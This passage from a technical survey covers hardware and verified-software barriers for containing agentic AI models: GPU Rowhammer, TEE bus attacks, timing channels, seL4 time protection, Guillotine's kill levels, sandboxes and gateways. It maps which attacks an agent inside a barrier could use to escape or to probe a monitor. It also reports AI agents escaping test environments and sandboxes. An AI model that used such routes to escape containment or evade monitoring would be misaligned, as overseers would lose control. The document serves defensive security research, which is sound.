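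Error correction stopped all of these attacks. It adds check bits to each block of data so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. After one bit flip, the original is still the closest valid pattern, so the hardware can restore it. After two flips, another valid pattern may be equally close, so the hardware can only report an error. After three, the closest valid pattern may be a wrong one, and the hardware then changes the data to that pattern without reporting an error.

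Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) defeated this protection in *GPUThor* by causing far more bit flips. Their best earlier attack on an A6000 caused 45 flips per gigabyte. With error correction off, the new attack caused about 114,000 per gigabyte on the A6000 and 378,000 on the A5000. The strongest comparable attack on ordinary DDR4 memory causes up to 550,000.

The number of double flips grows much faster than the number of single ones. If n flips land at random among N blocks, and n is much smaller than N, the expected number of blocks with exactly two flips is roughly n²/(2N), and with three roughly n³/(6N²). The part of the A5000's memory that Lin and colleagues tested had about 94,000 flips in 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes. The formulas predict about 266 double flips and 0.5 triple ones, and the team found 306 and 2. At *GPUHammer*'s rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, the first formula predicts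 about two double flips per million gigabytes. Error correction was a very good defense against the attack that existed in 2025, but a roughly 23,600-fold rise in flips made double flips over 500 million times more likely.

With error correction on, an unprivileged program crashed the A6000 about once an hour. Each crash makes the card unusable until someone resets it, and after about 18 hours of attack the card marks itself as defective. Lin and colleagues also took over the host computer after about four days of preparation.

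Shutting down the card after an uncorrectable error resembles a weak link, but the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs and the final steps of the takeover need less than one, so in Wolfgang's terms the weak link loses the race. This attack still requires the IOMMU to be off. A silent triple error does not trigger the shutdown, and the team used one to take over the host with the IOMMU on. They found only one such error on the A6000 with error correction enabled, so an attacker with a different card might have to search for much longer.

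The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports takeovers of all four cards in the study with error correction on. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three did not let them turn error correction on. The A100 server processor is also a concern, because it has the same type of error correction, which a triple flip would defeat. However, the team found no flips on the cards they tested that use HBM, the A100's type of memory.

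Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published a notice in August. NVIDIA advises users to turn on both error correction and the IOMMU, use data center products where security matters most, and watch for unusual memory errors, according to OSG (2026), a security bulletin for a network of research computers. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. Error correction takes 6.25 percent of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10 percent. Monitoring is useful because an attack normally causes many corrected errors first, although the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

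### Wires that someone can watch

TEEs encrypt main memory, so a person who taps the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory, should see only scrambled data. Servers from Intel and AMD do this in a way that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

An attacker who sees the same ciphertext twice at one address therefore knows that the data was the same both times. If a program stores one of only a few possible values there, the attacker can learn which ciphertext stands for which value and then read the values. Intel's earlier design for PCs had stronger protection, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave some of it up when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

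Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts to build a device that records traffic on the memory bus. It cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, and with such a key they could sign a false attestation on any computer. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own and ran AI workloads without any protection. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the ciphertext on the memory bus.

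For the model owner in the previous section, a forged attestation is worse than a leak from one server. The key service would release the key for the weights to a program running in ordinary memory, where the thief could copy the weights.

TEE.Fail was disclosed in October 2025, a few weeks after two similar attacks on the older DDR4 memory (The Hacker News, *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack*, 2025). Battering RAM used a $50 device against Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key for under $1,000. BadRAM, from December 2024, needed about $10 of equipment. It made a memory module report a false size, so that two addresses mapped to the same memory and a malicious host could tamper with a protected guest through the second address.

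AMD answered BadRAM with a firmware update that checks the reported size. For the bus attacks, Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models, and neither intends to issue a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Intel also indicated that new microcode cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. The manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centers that provide their own physical security, so their position is consistent. But many customers buy TEEs because they do not want to trust whoever runs the data center. Some services now accept attestations only from processors they know are in secure buildings, which brings back some of the trust in the operator that a TEE was supposed to replace.

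### Errors in the processor's logic

Goodin (2025) wrote in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that TEEs withstood a compromised operating system but not cheap physical attacks. In 2026, two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP showed that malicious host software can defeat its protections without physical access.

Researchers at the German institute CISPA published the first in January. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can disturb the circuit that tracks a program's stack, the memory where the program keeps its place between function calls. The attacker needs control of the host and a processor that runs two threads on each core. The researchers used this attack to skip password checks and take complete control of a confidential virtual machine without decrypting its memory.

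AMD had released corrected microcode in July 2025, six months before publication. A guest's attestation includes the microcode version, so a key service can withhold keys from an unpatched server. In *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, AMD rates the flaw as low severity, 3.2 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already have administrator rights on the host. That reasoning suits most flaws, but the rating is too low for SEV-SNP's users because SEV-SNP exists to protect guests from such an administrator.

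Theobald and AMD also disagree about which chips have the flaw. Theobald lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, while AMD lists its first two generations of EPYC server processors as unaffected. Those two generations do not support SEV-SNP, which may explain the difference.

The second attack, Fabricked, came from ETH Zurich in April. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that it exploits how the processor's internal network sets up memory routes at startup. A malicious cloud host can then read and write all of a protected guest's memory and forge its attestations. The attack requires no physical access, and the researchers reported a 100 percent success rate.

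Intel's newer technology, TDX, has also had problems. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists two attacks on it from 2024, TDXdown and Heckler. It also records that in 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check the signature on new microcode, which made it possible to load malicious microcode. Microcode helps define what instructions do, so an attacker who can replace it can invalidate any proof about software running on the chip.

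### Who could mount each attack

| Attacker | Attack | Affected products | Requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the barrier | Meltdown (2018) | Most Intel processors of the time | An ordinary program | Reads kernel memory |
| | Spectre (2018) | Most fast processors | An ordinary program | Reads other programs' secrets |
| | Foreshadow, virtual machine variant (2018) | Intel processors | Control of a guest's kernel | Reads data of the hypervisor or other guests |
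| | GPUHammer (2025) | NVIDIA A6000, error correction off | A program on the GPU | Corrupts data |
| | GDDRHammer, GeForge (2026) | NVIDIA Ampere cards, error correction off | A program on the GPU; IOMMU off | Takes over the host |
| | GPUBreach (2026) | NVIDIA A6000, error correction off | A program on the GPU | Takes over the host |
| | GPUThor (2026) | NVIDIA A6000, even with error correction on | A program on the GPU | Crashes the card or takes over the host |
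| The host's operator | Foreshadow (2018) | Intel SGX | Control of the operating system | Reads enclaves and forges attestations |
| | StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Takes over a protected guest |
| | Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Reads and changes protected guests; forges attestations |
| A person with physical access | BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Tampers with protected guests |
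| | Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Gets around memory encryption |
| | WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Extracts an attestation key |
| | TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA through forged attestations | Under $1,000 | Extracts keys and forges attestations |

An operator containing an agent should worry mainly about attacks that code inside the barrier can carry out. Meltdown and Spectre require only the ability to run programs, and the agent can write and run any program in its virtual machine. StackWarp and Fabricked require the host operator's powers. An agent with those powers would already have escaped, so these attacks would only help it reach other protected guests. Attacks that require a device on a memory module would need a person to attach it for the agent.

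Updates and careful placement reduce the danger from the processor attacks. An operator can give the agent its own server, or at least its own cores, as AWS does for most customers, which leaves few secrets nearby to read. This matters because attacks that can only read may still lead to an escape. For instance, if the agent learned the gateway's secret key, it could use that key from anywhere it could reach.

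The Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors require the attacker to run their own program on the card. A model that is only served from a GPU does not do this, since the serving program decides what the card executes and the model supplies only text. An agent that trains or tests other models does need to run its own GPU programs. A sensible precaution would be to give it a separate card with HBM memory, in a machine with the IOMMU enabled. The card that holds the agent's own weights should be in a different machine.

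Most agents probably have easier ways to escape than attacking hardware. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 did so in August, both without needing a hardware flaw.

A thief could use any attack in the table to steal a model's weights. One who rents a virtual machine on the same server starts with code running inside the barrier, and a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider has the operator's powers. A customer with the model installed on its own premises has physical access. This last case is the hardest to defend against, because the manufacturers exclude physical attacks and the cheapest one costs $10. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing ciphertext.

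### Timing channels

Spectre and Meltdown use the cache to get a secret out, but programs can leak information through the cache without any speculation. Suppose the agent and the gateway take turns on one core. The agent fills the cache with its own data. When the gateway runs, its data pushes out some of the agent's. On its next turn, the agent measures which of its data has become slow to access and learns which parts of memory the gateway used. If the gateway's memory use depends on the secret key, the agent learns something about the key.

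Timing channels are a serious threat to keys and passwords but a slow way to steal a large model, because larger secrets take longer to leak. At one bit per turn and 100 turns a second, a 256-bit key would leak in under three seconds. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each would take about 350 years at the same rate.

Chip manufacturers largely leave the problem to programmers. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* classes a set of such leaks as outside SEV-SNP's threat model and recommends code whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. That works for a short cryptographic routine, but nobody is likely to rewrite an entire operating system that way.

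### Time protection in seL4

seL4's researchers want the kernel to prevent these leaks for every program, just as it already protects memory. They call this time protection. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes three measures, which Ge and colleagues first built into seL4 in 2019.

The kernel divides the large caches outside the core, so that one domain's data cannot push out another's. It can do this without special hardware because a page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold it. Pages that compete for the same part have the same "color", and

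number of colors = cache size / (ways × page size),

where the ways are the places in which the cache can store any one item. A 1-megabyte cache with 16 ways and 4-kilobyte pages has 16 colors. The kernel could give eight to the agent and eight to the gateway, which would also divide the machine's memory in half.

The small caches inside the core have too few colors to divide, so the kernel flushes them, along with the records the processor uses for its predictions, whenever it switches domains. Flushing resets both to fixed contents, so the next domain finds the same state whatever the previous one did.

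The flush itself can leak information, because it takes longer if the last domain left a lot of modified data in the cache. The kernel therefore pads the switch to a fixed length. If the longest possible switch takes W and this one took f, the kernel waits W − f before starting the next domain. Choosing W depends on the kind of worst-case timing analysis that Sillitoe is rebuilding for RISC-V. Padding also uses processor time. If W were 0.1 milliseconds and each turn lasted 10 milliseconds, switching would take about 1 percent of the time.

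Ge and colleagues tested the design on Arm and Intel processors by measuring how much one domain could learn about another from timing. The design closed or greatly reduced the channels they tested. Some leakage remained on Intel processors because software could not reset all of the chip's internal state. Researchers later moved to RISC-V, where they could modify the processor and add the missing reset.

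Communication between domains is harder to protect. Suppose an operator lets an agent write a log that a monitor reads, but does not want the agent to know which entries the monitor checks. The two must share a page of memory, which occupies the same part of the cache for both. When the monitor reads an entry, it changes the cache's contents, and the agent can detect this by timing its own access to the page. Giving the monitor permission to read the log therefore also lets information flow from the monitor back to the agent.

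Sethu, a student at UNSW Sydney, tested several ways around this on ordinary hardware in 2025. Copying the data between separate pages is slow, and reserving colors for shared pages wastes space. Loading other data to push the shared data out of the cache does not fully stop the leak. Sison's group now uses Cheshire, an open-source RISC-V design with a cache that software can divide and flush one part at a time. The group is still adding the padding that these flushes need. No commercial server processor covered earlier in this comparison offers a complete set of such controls.

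### The state of the proof in July 2026

A full model of a modern cache would be too complicated to reason about, so researchers instead record which addresses the kernel accesses. If the kernel accesses only addresses in one domain's share of the cache while working for that domain, its work cannot change how quickly another domain can access its data, whatever the exact timing.

The project published a formal definition of time protection in 2023, and the plan from there is to:

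1. prove that the abstract specification of seL4 satisfies the definition;
2. extend the refinement proof so that it carries information about touched addresses;
3. prove time protection for the C code;
4. build protected communication between domains;
5. prove that this communication leaks nothing in the forbidden direction.

Sison reported in July 2026 that the first proof was still in progress. Its central claim is that the kernel's references to objects never lead outside a fixed set of permitted addresses. Student projects on the refinement and on communication had begun.

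Even after the first three steps, the theorem would not cover the agent and its gateway, because it assumes that domains never communicate. The work also targets 64-bit RISC-V, where seL4's proofs do not yet include virtual machines, so it would not apply to an agent's Linux guest. On several cores, programs that run at the same time compete for the memory bus, and one can slow another down even if they share no cache. Dividing the cache and flushing the core do not prevent this, so the hardware would also have to divide the memory bandwidth.

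### Speculation on CHERI processors

CHERI's proofs have the same limitation as seL4's, because monotonicity describes only the capabilities that completed instructions produce. A processor might start a load before checking the capability's bounds, then cancel the load if the check fails. The program would never receive the data, but it might still be able to infer the data from the cache, much as in Meltdown.

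CHERI can also make speculation safer. In a common form of Spectre, the processor wrongly predicts that an address will pass a bounds check in the program's code and reads beyond the end of a buffer. A CHERI chip that checks the pointer's bounds before every load, including speculative ones, can block the read. This protection depends on how each manufacturer designs the circuits, because the instruction set does not guarantee it.

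Bounds checks do not help when the processor predicts the wrong destination for a jump. The processor may then briefly run one compartment's code with another's capabilities, which pass the checks because they are valid. Compartments in one program share an address space and may share the processor's prediction records, so they could be easier to attack this way than separate processes. A chip needs additional rules about what speculative code may do when control passes between compartments.

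*SCHERI* suggests that designers can prove such rules, at least for a particular design, but its result does not apply to Morello, which also speculates. CHERIoT's small Ibex core largely avoids the problem because it executes instructions in order and speculates very little.

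## Running an agentic model behind a verified or hardware barrier

An operator who wants a strong barrier around an agentic model first has to decide what goes inside it. The weights, the tools and the gateway to the outside world can run separately, and they need very different amounts of hardware. The operator can:

- put the whole model inside the barrier, including the weights and the accelerators;
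- put only the tools inside, meaning the command line and any code the agent writes;
- keep the agent in an ordinary sandbox and build only the gateway on verified software.

### The size of a large model

The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupy 1,050 GB. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of an NVIDIA B200 accelerator as 183 GB. Since 1,050 / 183 ≈ 5.7, the weights need at least six B200s. Six would leave only 48 GB for the working data that the serving program keeps for every conversation, so an operator would probably use a full server with eight. On accelerators with 288 GB each, four are enough, with 102 GB to spare. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would need at least three B200s or two of the larger accelerators.

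Accelerators that share a model usually have to combine their results many times for each word of the answer, so they need very fast links to each other. They also need a host computer, which sends them commands through a large driver and exchanges data with them by DMA. Asad and Grunseid's server has two Intel processors and eight B200 accelerators.

No verified kernel covers a machine like this. seL4's proofs apply to one core and leave out the IOMMU, and on Intel processors they do not include integrity or virtual machines. But some of the unverified parts matter much more than others. Suppose the model, its serving program and the accelerator driver all run in one virtual machine, with the accelerators assigned to it:

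| Part | Could a fault let the model out? | Could a fault expose the weights? | Closest existing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor on many cores | Yes | Yes, unless a TEE also protects the virtual machine | SeKVM; core operations of the Nitro Isolation Engine |
| Code that sets up the IOMMU | Yes | Yes, unless a TEE also protects the virtual machine | SeKVM, for Arm |
| Accelerator driver | No, because it is inside the barrier | Yes | None known |
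| Accelerator firmware | No, if the IOMMU works | Yes | None known |
| Links between accelerators | No, if they connect only accelerators inside the barrier | Yes | None known |
| Serving program | No, because it is inside the barrier | Yes | None known |

Containing a large model is easier than keeping its weights secret. A bug in the driver could give an attacker control of the model's virtual machine, but the designers already have to assume that a hostile model controls it. The GPUBreach attack took over a host through the host's driver even with the IOMMU on. With the driver inside the barrier, the same attack would give the attacker much less.

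SeKVM is a multicore hypervisor with verified DMA protection, and the hypervisor itself is also verified, so a verified barrier around an accelerator server looks technically feasible, though nobody appears to have built one. SeKVM is a research prototype for Arm, and AWS's proof does not yet cover the code that manages PCI devices, which include accelerators.

### The cost of confidential accelerators

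Companies can already buy confidential accelerators that, when attached to a confidential virtual machine, enclose the whole model. They are built to protect the weights from the host and don't contain the model, but measurements of their overhead indicate how much overhead to expect from a barrier around this much hardware.

| Workload | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one B200, with patched software | Usually under 1% |
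| Answering requests on four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight B200s | About 3% |
| Answering requests on one B200, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Answering requests on an H100, the previous generation | 4–8% |

The H100 figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025). The rest come from Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai and presumably benefit from low figures, but who also report the configurations that perform badly.

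Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the host and the accelerator rather than from calculation. Each command the host sends to start work on a B200 crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. With standard software, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 of these commands to produce the next word for a group of eight users, adding about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. The software can avoid nearly all of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a single command. Standard software also normally lets the accelerator calculate while results travel back to the host. Confidential mode forces it to wait, which causes the 34–39 percent penalty in the table. That penalty lasts until a patch restores the overlap.

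Encryption between accelerators is harder to avoid. It slows their links by 10 to 18 percent and makes small messages take about four times as long. Training slows down more than answering requests does because it spends more time exchanging data.

Loading the model also takes longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate of 3.5 GB per second into a B200, compared with 51.6 GB per second normally. At those rates, eight B200s each loading an eighth of the 1,050 GB would take about 37 seconds instead of 2.5. This matters little for a server that keeps the same model in memory for days.

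Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the protection works. They also found that confidential mode disables some of NVIDIA's timing and profiling tools to prevent them from leaking protected data. An operator who wanted to monitor a model's activity inside the accelerator would lose those tools too.

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) put a complete agent inside this kind of hardware and added a monitor. The agent's control program runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine and its model runs on a confidential H100 GPU. For each user request, the system lists in advance the tool calls it expects and the system calls it will allow, and the monitor blocks any action that does not match. Regulators can check signed records of every action without seeing the weights. But Duddu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only outside material, such as a web page with hidden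 instructions, and that the models come from trusted sources. Their design would need a different security argument to contain a hostile model.

### Guillotine's separate processors

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that the model may be actively trying to escape, and proposes a hypervisor with its own hardware. In an ordinary server, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same cores, so a guest can learn about the hypervisor from the state of a cache. Guillotine has *hypervisor cores* that run only the hypervisor and *model cores* that run only the model's code. Each group has its own caches and main memory, and no wires connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory.

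The connection in the other direction gives the hypervisor almost complete control. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or turn it off. Before the model starts, the hypervisor can also lock the model cores' page tables so that nobody can add or change executable code.

The two sides share one region of memory for requests to devices. Mickens and colleagues call each permitted route to a device a *port*, and the hypervisor decides which ports the model has. To send data over the network:

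1. The model's code writes the request in the shared region and signals a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request and rejects it if it is unreasonable.
3. If it accepts the request, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself and writes the result in the shared region.
4. It signals the model core, which reads the result.

The hardware limits how often model cores can send signals, so a flood of requests cannot keep the hypervisor permanently busy. The model never controls a device directly, so it cannot use DMA to attack the hypervisor. But as with the Request page in the seL4 example, the hypervisor has to copy each request before checking it.

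This separation also reduces the amount of code that needs a proof. The hypervisor does not need second-stage page tables, because the wiring keeps the model out of the hypervisor's memory. It also does not need to divide a core's time among guests. Mickens and colleagues want the remaining software formally verified and cite seL4 as evidence that this is possible.

The design's lock on executable code fits poorly with current agents. A coding agent could not compile a program and run it on the model cores, so it would need another computer for its tools. The lock also would not stop an agent with a Python interpreter from running new programs, because the interpreter reads them as data.

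Accelerators are the larger difficulty. They do most of a model's computation, but Guillotine treats them as devices behind ports, and the hardware changes it describes in detail are to the processor cores. If a hypervisor core had to spend 10 microseconds checking each of the 185 commands in the earlier example, the checks would add about 1.9 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Combining the commands would save most of this time but give the hypervisor fewer chances to inspect intermediate results.

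Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements, and they acknowledge that their discussion of very powerful models is speculative. In their paper, Guillotine requires new hardware from the start, although *Governed MCP* (2026) describes it as a hypervisor for existing processors, with custom chips as a later step. They also leave the hardest judgment, whether the model is misbehaving, to a separate detector that they treat as a black box and as part of the trusted computing base.

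### Shutdown levels and weak links

Guillotine has six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens | Physical work needed to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under normal supervision | None |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more of the activity | None |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but stays powered on so that people can examine it | None |
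| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system physically damages the cables | Replace the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Build a replacement |

Seven administrators share control. At least five must agree to relax the isolation, but any three can tighten it. If a model won over four of them, it could not free itself, and the other three could still shut it down. If it won over five, it could free itself, and the remaining two would be too few to shut it down. If a model persuaded each administrator independently with a probability of 10 percent, it would win over at least five about once in 5,700 attempts. However, an argument that convinces one administrator may well convince the others, so their failures may be correlated, like those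 of two strong links exposed to the same fire. The low threshold for tightening also means that three mistaken or malicious administrators could order the destruction of a data center.

The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular heartbeat signals. The system goes offline if either side stops receiving them or if the hypervisor detects an internal error. The heartbeat is the closest thing in Guillotine to a weak link, because losing it shuts the system down without anyone having to notice the problem or vote.

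A weapon's weak link responds directly to the danger, since the heat that threatens the strong link also melts the capacitor. A heartbeat stops only if the attack interrupts it, so an attacker who took over the hypervisor without crashing it could keep sending heartbeats while the model escaped. The kill switches also have to work on demand, whereas the capacitor's material makes it fail in the heat. A relay that needs constant power to keep the network connected would be closer to a weak link, because it would open by itself if the power or the control signal failed. Mickens and colleagues do not specify how their switches work.

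Even a reliable heartbeat can stop theft only if the system goes offline before the data has been copied out. Copying 1,050 GB of weights over a 10-gigabit network connection takes about 14 minutes, so a system that went offline within a few seconds would keep almost all of them from being copied. A stolen password fits in a single network packet and would be sent before the first heartbeat was missed.

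The shutdown levels also differ in permanence. A weak link leaves the weapon irreversibly inoperable, but Guillotine's offline level is meant to be reversible. Administrators are probably more willing to use a shutdown they can reverse, especially if the detector raises false alarms. Immolation permanently destroys the equipment but does not affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

### Sandboxes for the agent's tools

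The tools need far less hardware than the model. In the tests of Airlock, an agent-isolation design described below, the model ran on a remote service, while the agent program and all its local tools ran on two processor cores with 2 GB of memory. That is about 1/500 of the memory the example model's weights would fill.

Red Hat describes this as separating an agent's "brain" from its "hands" and says that both the Responses API (from OpenAI) and Anthropic's Managed Agents follow the pattern. The model and the program that directs it run in one place, and the commands run in disposable sandboxes that hold no passwords or keys. Most such sandboxes use one of three techniques:

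- A **container** relies on the host's own Linux kernel, so a single flaw there can let the agent out.
- **gVisor** puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the agent and the host. This program handles most system calls itself, so the agent reaches much less of the host's kernel.
- **Firecracker** runs a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and only a few virtual devices. An attacker has to get past Firecracker or Linux's KVM hypervisor.

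gVisor can run more than the tools. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, put three agents, their web browsers and the program serving their models in separate gVisor sandboxes, on a machine with eight small accelerators. They admit that the setup makes no practical sense, but it shows that an operator can sandbox nearly every part of an agent without rewriting it. It also produced a small surprise. One agent had taken a screenshot and had no means of displaying it in the chat, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting site and replied with a link. The sandbox was working as intended.

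In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) list start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for Docker containers, 200 for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker. Their own competing tool starts in about 6 milliseconds, and they argue that the longer delays add up because agents run so many short commands. A 50-millisecond Python script would take three times as long in a fresh Firecracker microVM. But an operator can keep one microVM open for a whole task. Tasks in the Airlock tests took about 86 seconds on average, so one Firecracker start would lengthen them by about 0.1 percent. Wang and Zheng's tool is faster because it relies on the host's kernel, and their threat model excludes flaws in that kernel.

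Once a sandbox is running, the isolation usually adds much less delay than the model does. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, whereas the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. The slowdown from isolation is greater for programs that make very many system calls, such as build tools.

None of these sandboxes has a correctness proof for the whole barrier. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting configuration mistakes and bugs. It also cites earlier vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

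An operator can already get a partly verified barrier by running each agent's tools in a separate virtual machine on AWS's Graviton5 servers. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* calls this a stronger guarantee for untrusted agent code than any competing cloud service offers. Graviton5 virtual machines cost about 9 percent more than the previous generation and are about 25 percent faster, so customers get the proof without losing performance. InfoQ also reports that Meta will deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its agents.

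The guarantee depends on how the operator divides agents among virtual machines. AWS's proof covers only the boundaries between virtual machines, so if a company runs fifty agents in fifty containers inside one virtual machine, the proof doesn't cover the boundaries between those agents.

seL4's 64-bit Arm version can also run the agent's Linux system in a virtual machine, but its single-core limit would waste nearly all of a 192-core server. The missing IOMMU proof matters less here, because command-line tools do not need direct control of a device. seL4 could therefore hold a single agent's tools on a small computer today, but it is not a practical replacement for a cloud provider's hypervisor.

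### A gateway in its own virtual machine

The gateway controls which of the agent's requests reach the outside world, so it is often more important than the sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes gateways that companies can already install between agents and their tools. Such a gateway has to check the tool's arguments as well as its name. An agent that manages a website may need the command that changes how many copies of the site are running, but setting that number to zero takes the site offline. The gateway therefore sends the tool's name, its arguments and the user's identity to a separate program that applies the company's rules.

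A gateway helps only if the agent cannot go around it. *Governed MCP*, which builds one into an experimental operating system's kernel, reports 59 paths that a program could use. The gateway controlled 43, and the paper lists six as still unguarded. Counting paths this way can miss some, whereas in the seL4 example, authority confinement proves that no path to the network card exists outside the policy.

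Abdollahi and colleagues built the most complete hardware-isolated gateway among recent designs. They run the agent and its gateway in two separate Realms, the confidential virtual machines of Arm CCA, and treat both the agent and the host as possibly malicious. Airlock changes Arm's firmware so that the agent's Realm can share memory only with the gateway and not with the host. When the agent tries to open a web connection:

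1. A helper program in the agent's Realm intercepts the request and passes it to the gateway through the shared memory.
2. The gateway checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
3. The gateway adds a record of the connection to a log on a remote server, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
4. The gateway opens the connection and replaces the fake key in the agent's request with the real one.

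An agent that takes over its own Linux kernel can bypass the helper and send any request, but the gateway still checks each one. If the agent also took over the gateway, it would get the real keys, but it could not erase the records already on the remote server.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each. Average completion time rose 7 percent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The slowdown was small because the agent spent over 70 percent of its time waiting for the model. Work on the machine itself took 33 percent longer, and bulk transfers between the two Realms were 51 to 70 percent slower than between two programs in one virtual machine. The remote log added another 4 percent, mainly because each new secure connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for its record.

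These figures are estimates, because Abdollahi and colleagues had no commercial processor with Arm CCA and used a small development board that imitates it in software. The gateway isn't verified, and its trusted computing base includes a full Linux kernel. The whole system adds about 12,600 lines of new code, more than seL4 has, and 629 of those lines are in the firmware. The proof for an early version of Arm's firmware does not cover Airlock's changes. The agent's Realm could also still leak information, because it contacts the host when it reads certain device settings and could encode data in when and how it does so.

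### A gateway on verified software

The gateway is the part of an agentic system best suited to today's verified kernels. Airlock's gateway ran on one core with 1 GB of memory, so seL4's single-core limit would hardly matter. A gateway also needs no Linux guest, so an operator could use the 32-bit Arm or 64-bit RISC-V versions of seL4, which have the most complete proofs.

The operator can put such a gateway on a small separate computer and connect the agent's server to the internet only through it. Even if the agent escaped from its container and took over the server's kernel and all its devices, its traffic would still have to pass through the gateway. This arrangement resembles Guillotine's separate cores because the two computers share no caches or memory. It works with ordinary accelerators and an unverified sandbox, and it costs little compared with an eight-B200 server. People still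 have to make sure that the server has no other connection, such as a wireless card or a separate network port for administrators.

Besides the kernel, the gateway needs drivers for two network cards, software for network connections and encryption, code that interprets web requests, and the program that applies the rules. No complete verified gateway of this kind appears to exist. The network drivers need proofs too, because the cards use DMA. Work on Ethernet drivers is already under way, so this gap looks easier to close than the one for accelerator drivers, which have no proofs at all.

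People would still have to use judgment in writing the gateway's rules. A company that lets an agent use hundreds of tools needs rules for each tool's arguments, and a proof can show only that the gateway applies those rules correctly.

### AI models that find software flaws

AI agents weaken the usual argument against formal verification, which is that it costs too much for the flaws it removes. Careful review and testing find most serious flaws, and human attackers have limited time to look for the rest, but agents can search cheaply, in many copies at once. Abdollahi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that describes several escapes from different sandboxes during training. An agent also starts inside the barrier, where it can test ideas directly, and a kernel, unlike a strong link, does not lock after a wrong guess.

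As a simplified model, suppose that a barrier contains F exploitable flaws and that an attacker finds each one independently with probability q. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᶠ.

| Flaws in the barrier | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A small barrier with ten flaws is quite safe from the weakest attacker in the table, but it fails more than half the time against one a hundred times better at finding flaws. Only the last row stays the same as attackers improve. A proof puts a barrier in that row for the flaws it rules out, but the proof's assumptions can still contain others.

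However, defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws first. If the defender's model is at least as good as the attacker's, the remaining flaws will mostly be ones that the attacker also misses, so treating the probabilities above as independent overstates the danger. This defense works less well when a company tests a model more capable than any it has used before, because the agent inside the barrier may notice flaws that every earlier model missed. The company could ask the new model to examine the barrier, but it would have to trust the model to report everything it found.

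A proof covers every possible program, so it holds no matter how capable the system that wrote the program is. AI models may also make proofs easier to produce, as the results of Stepwise and AutoReal suggest. Attackers would then concentrate on what the proof leaves out, such as the processor and seL4's unverified code, where Anthropic has already reported faults.

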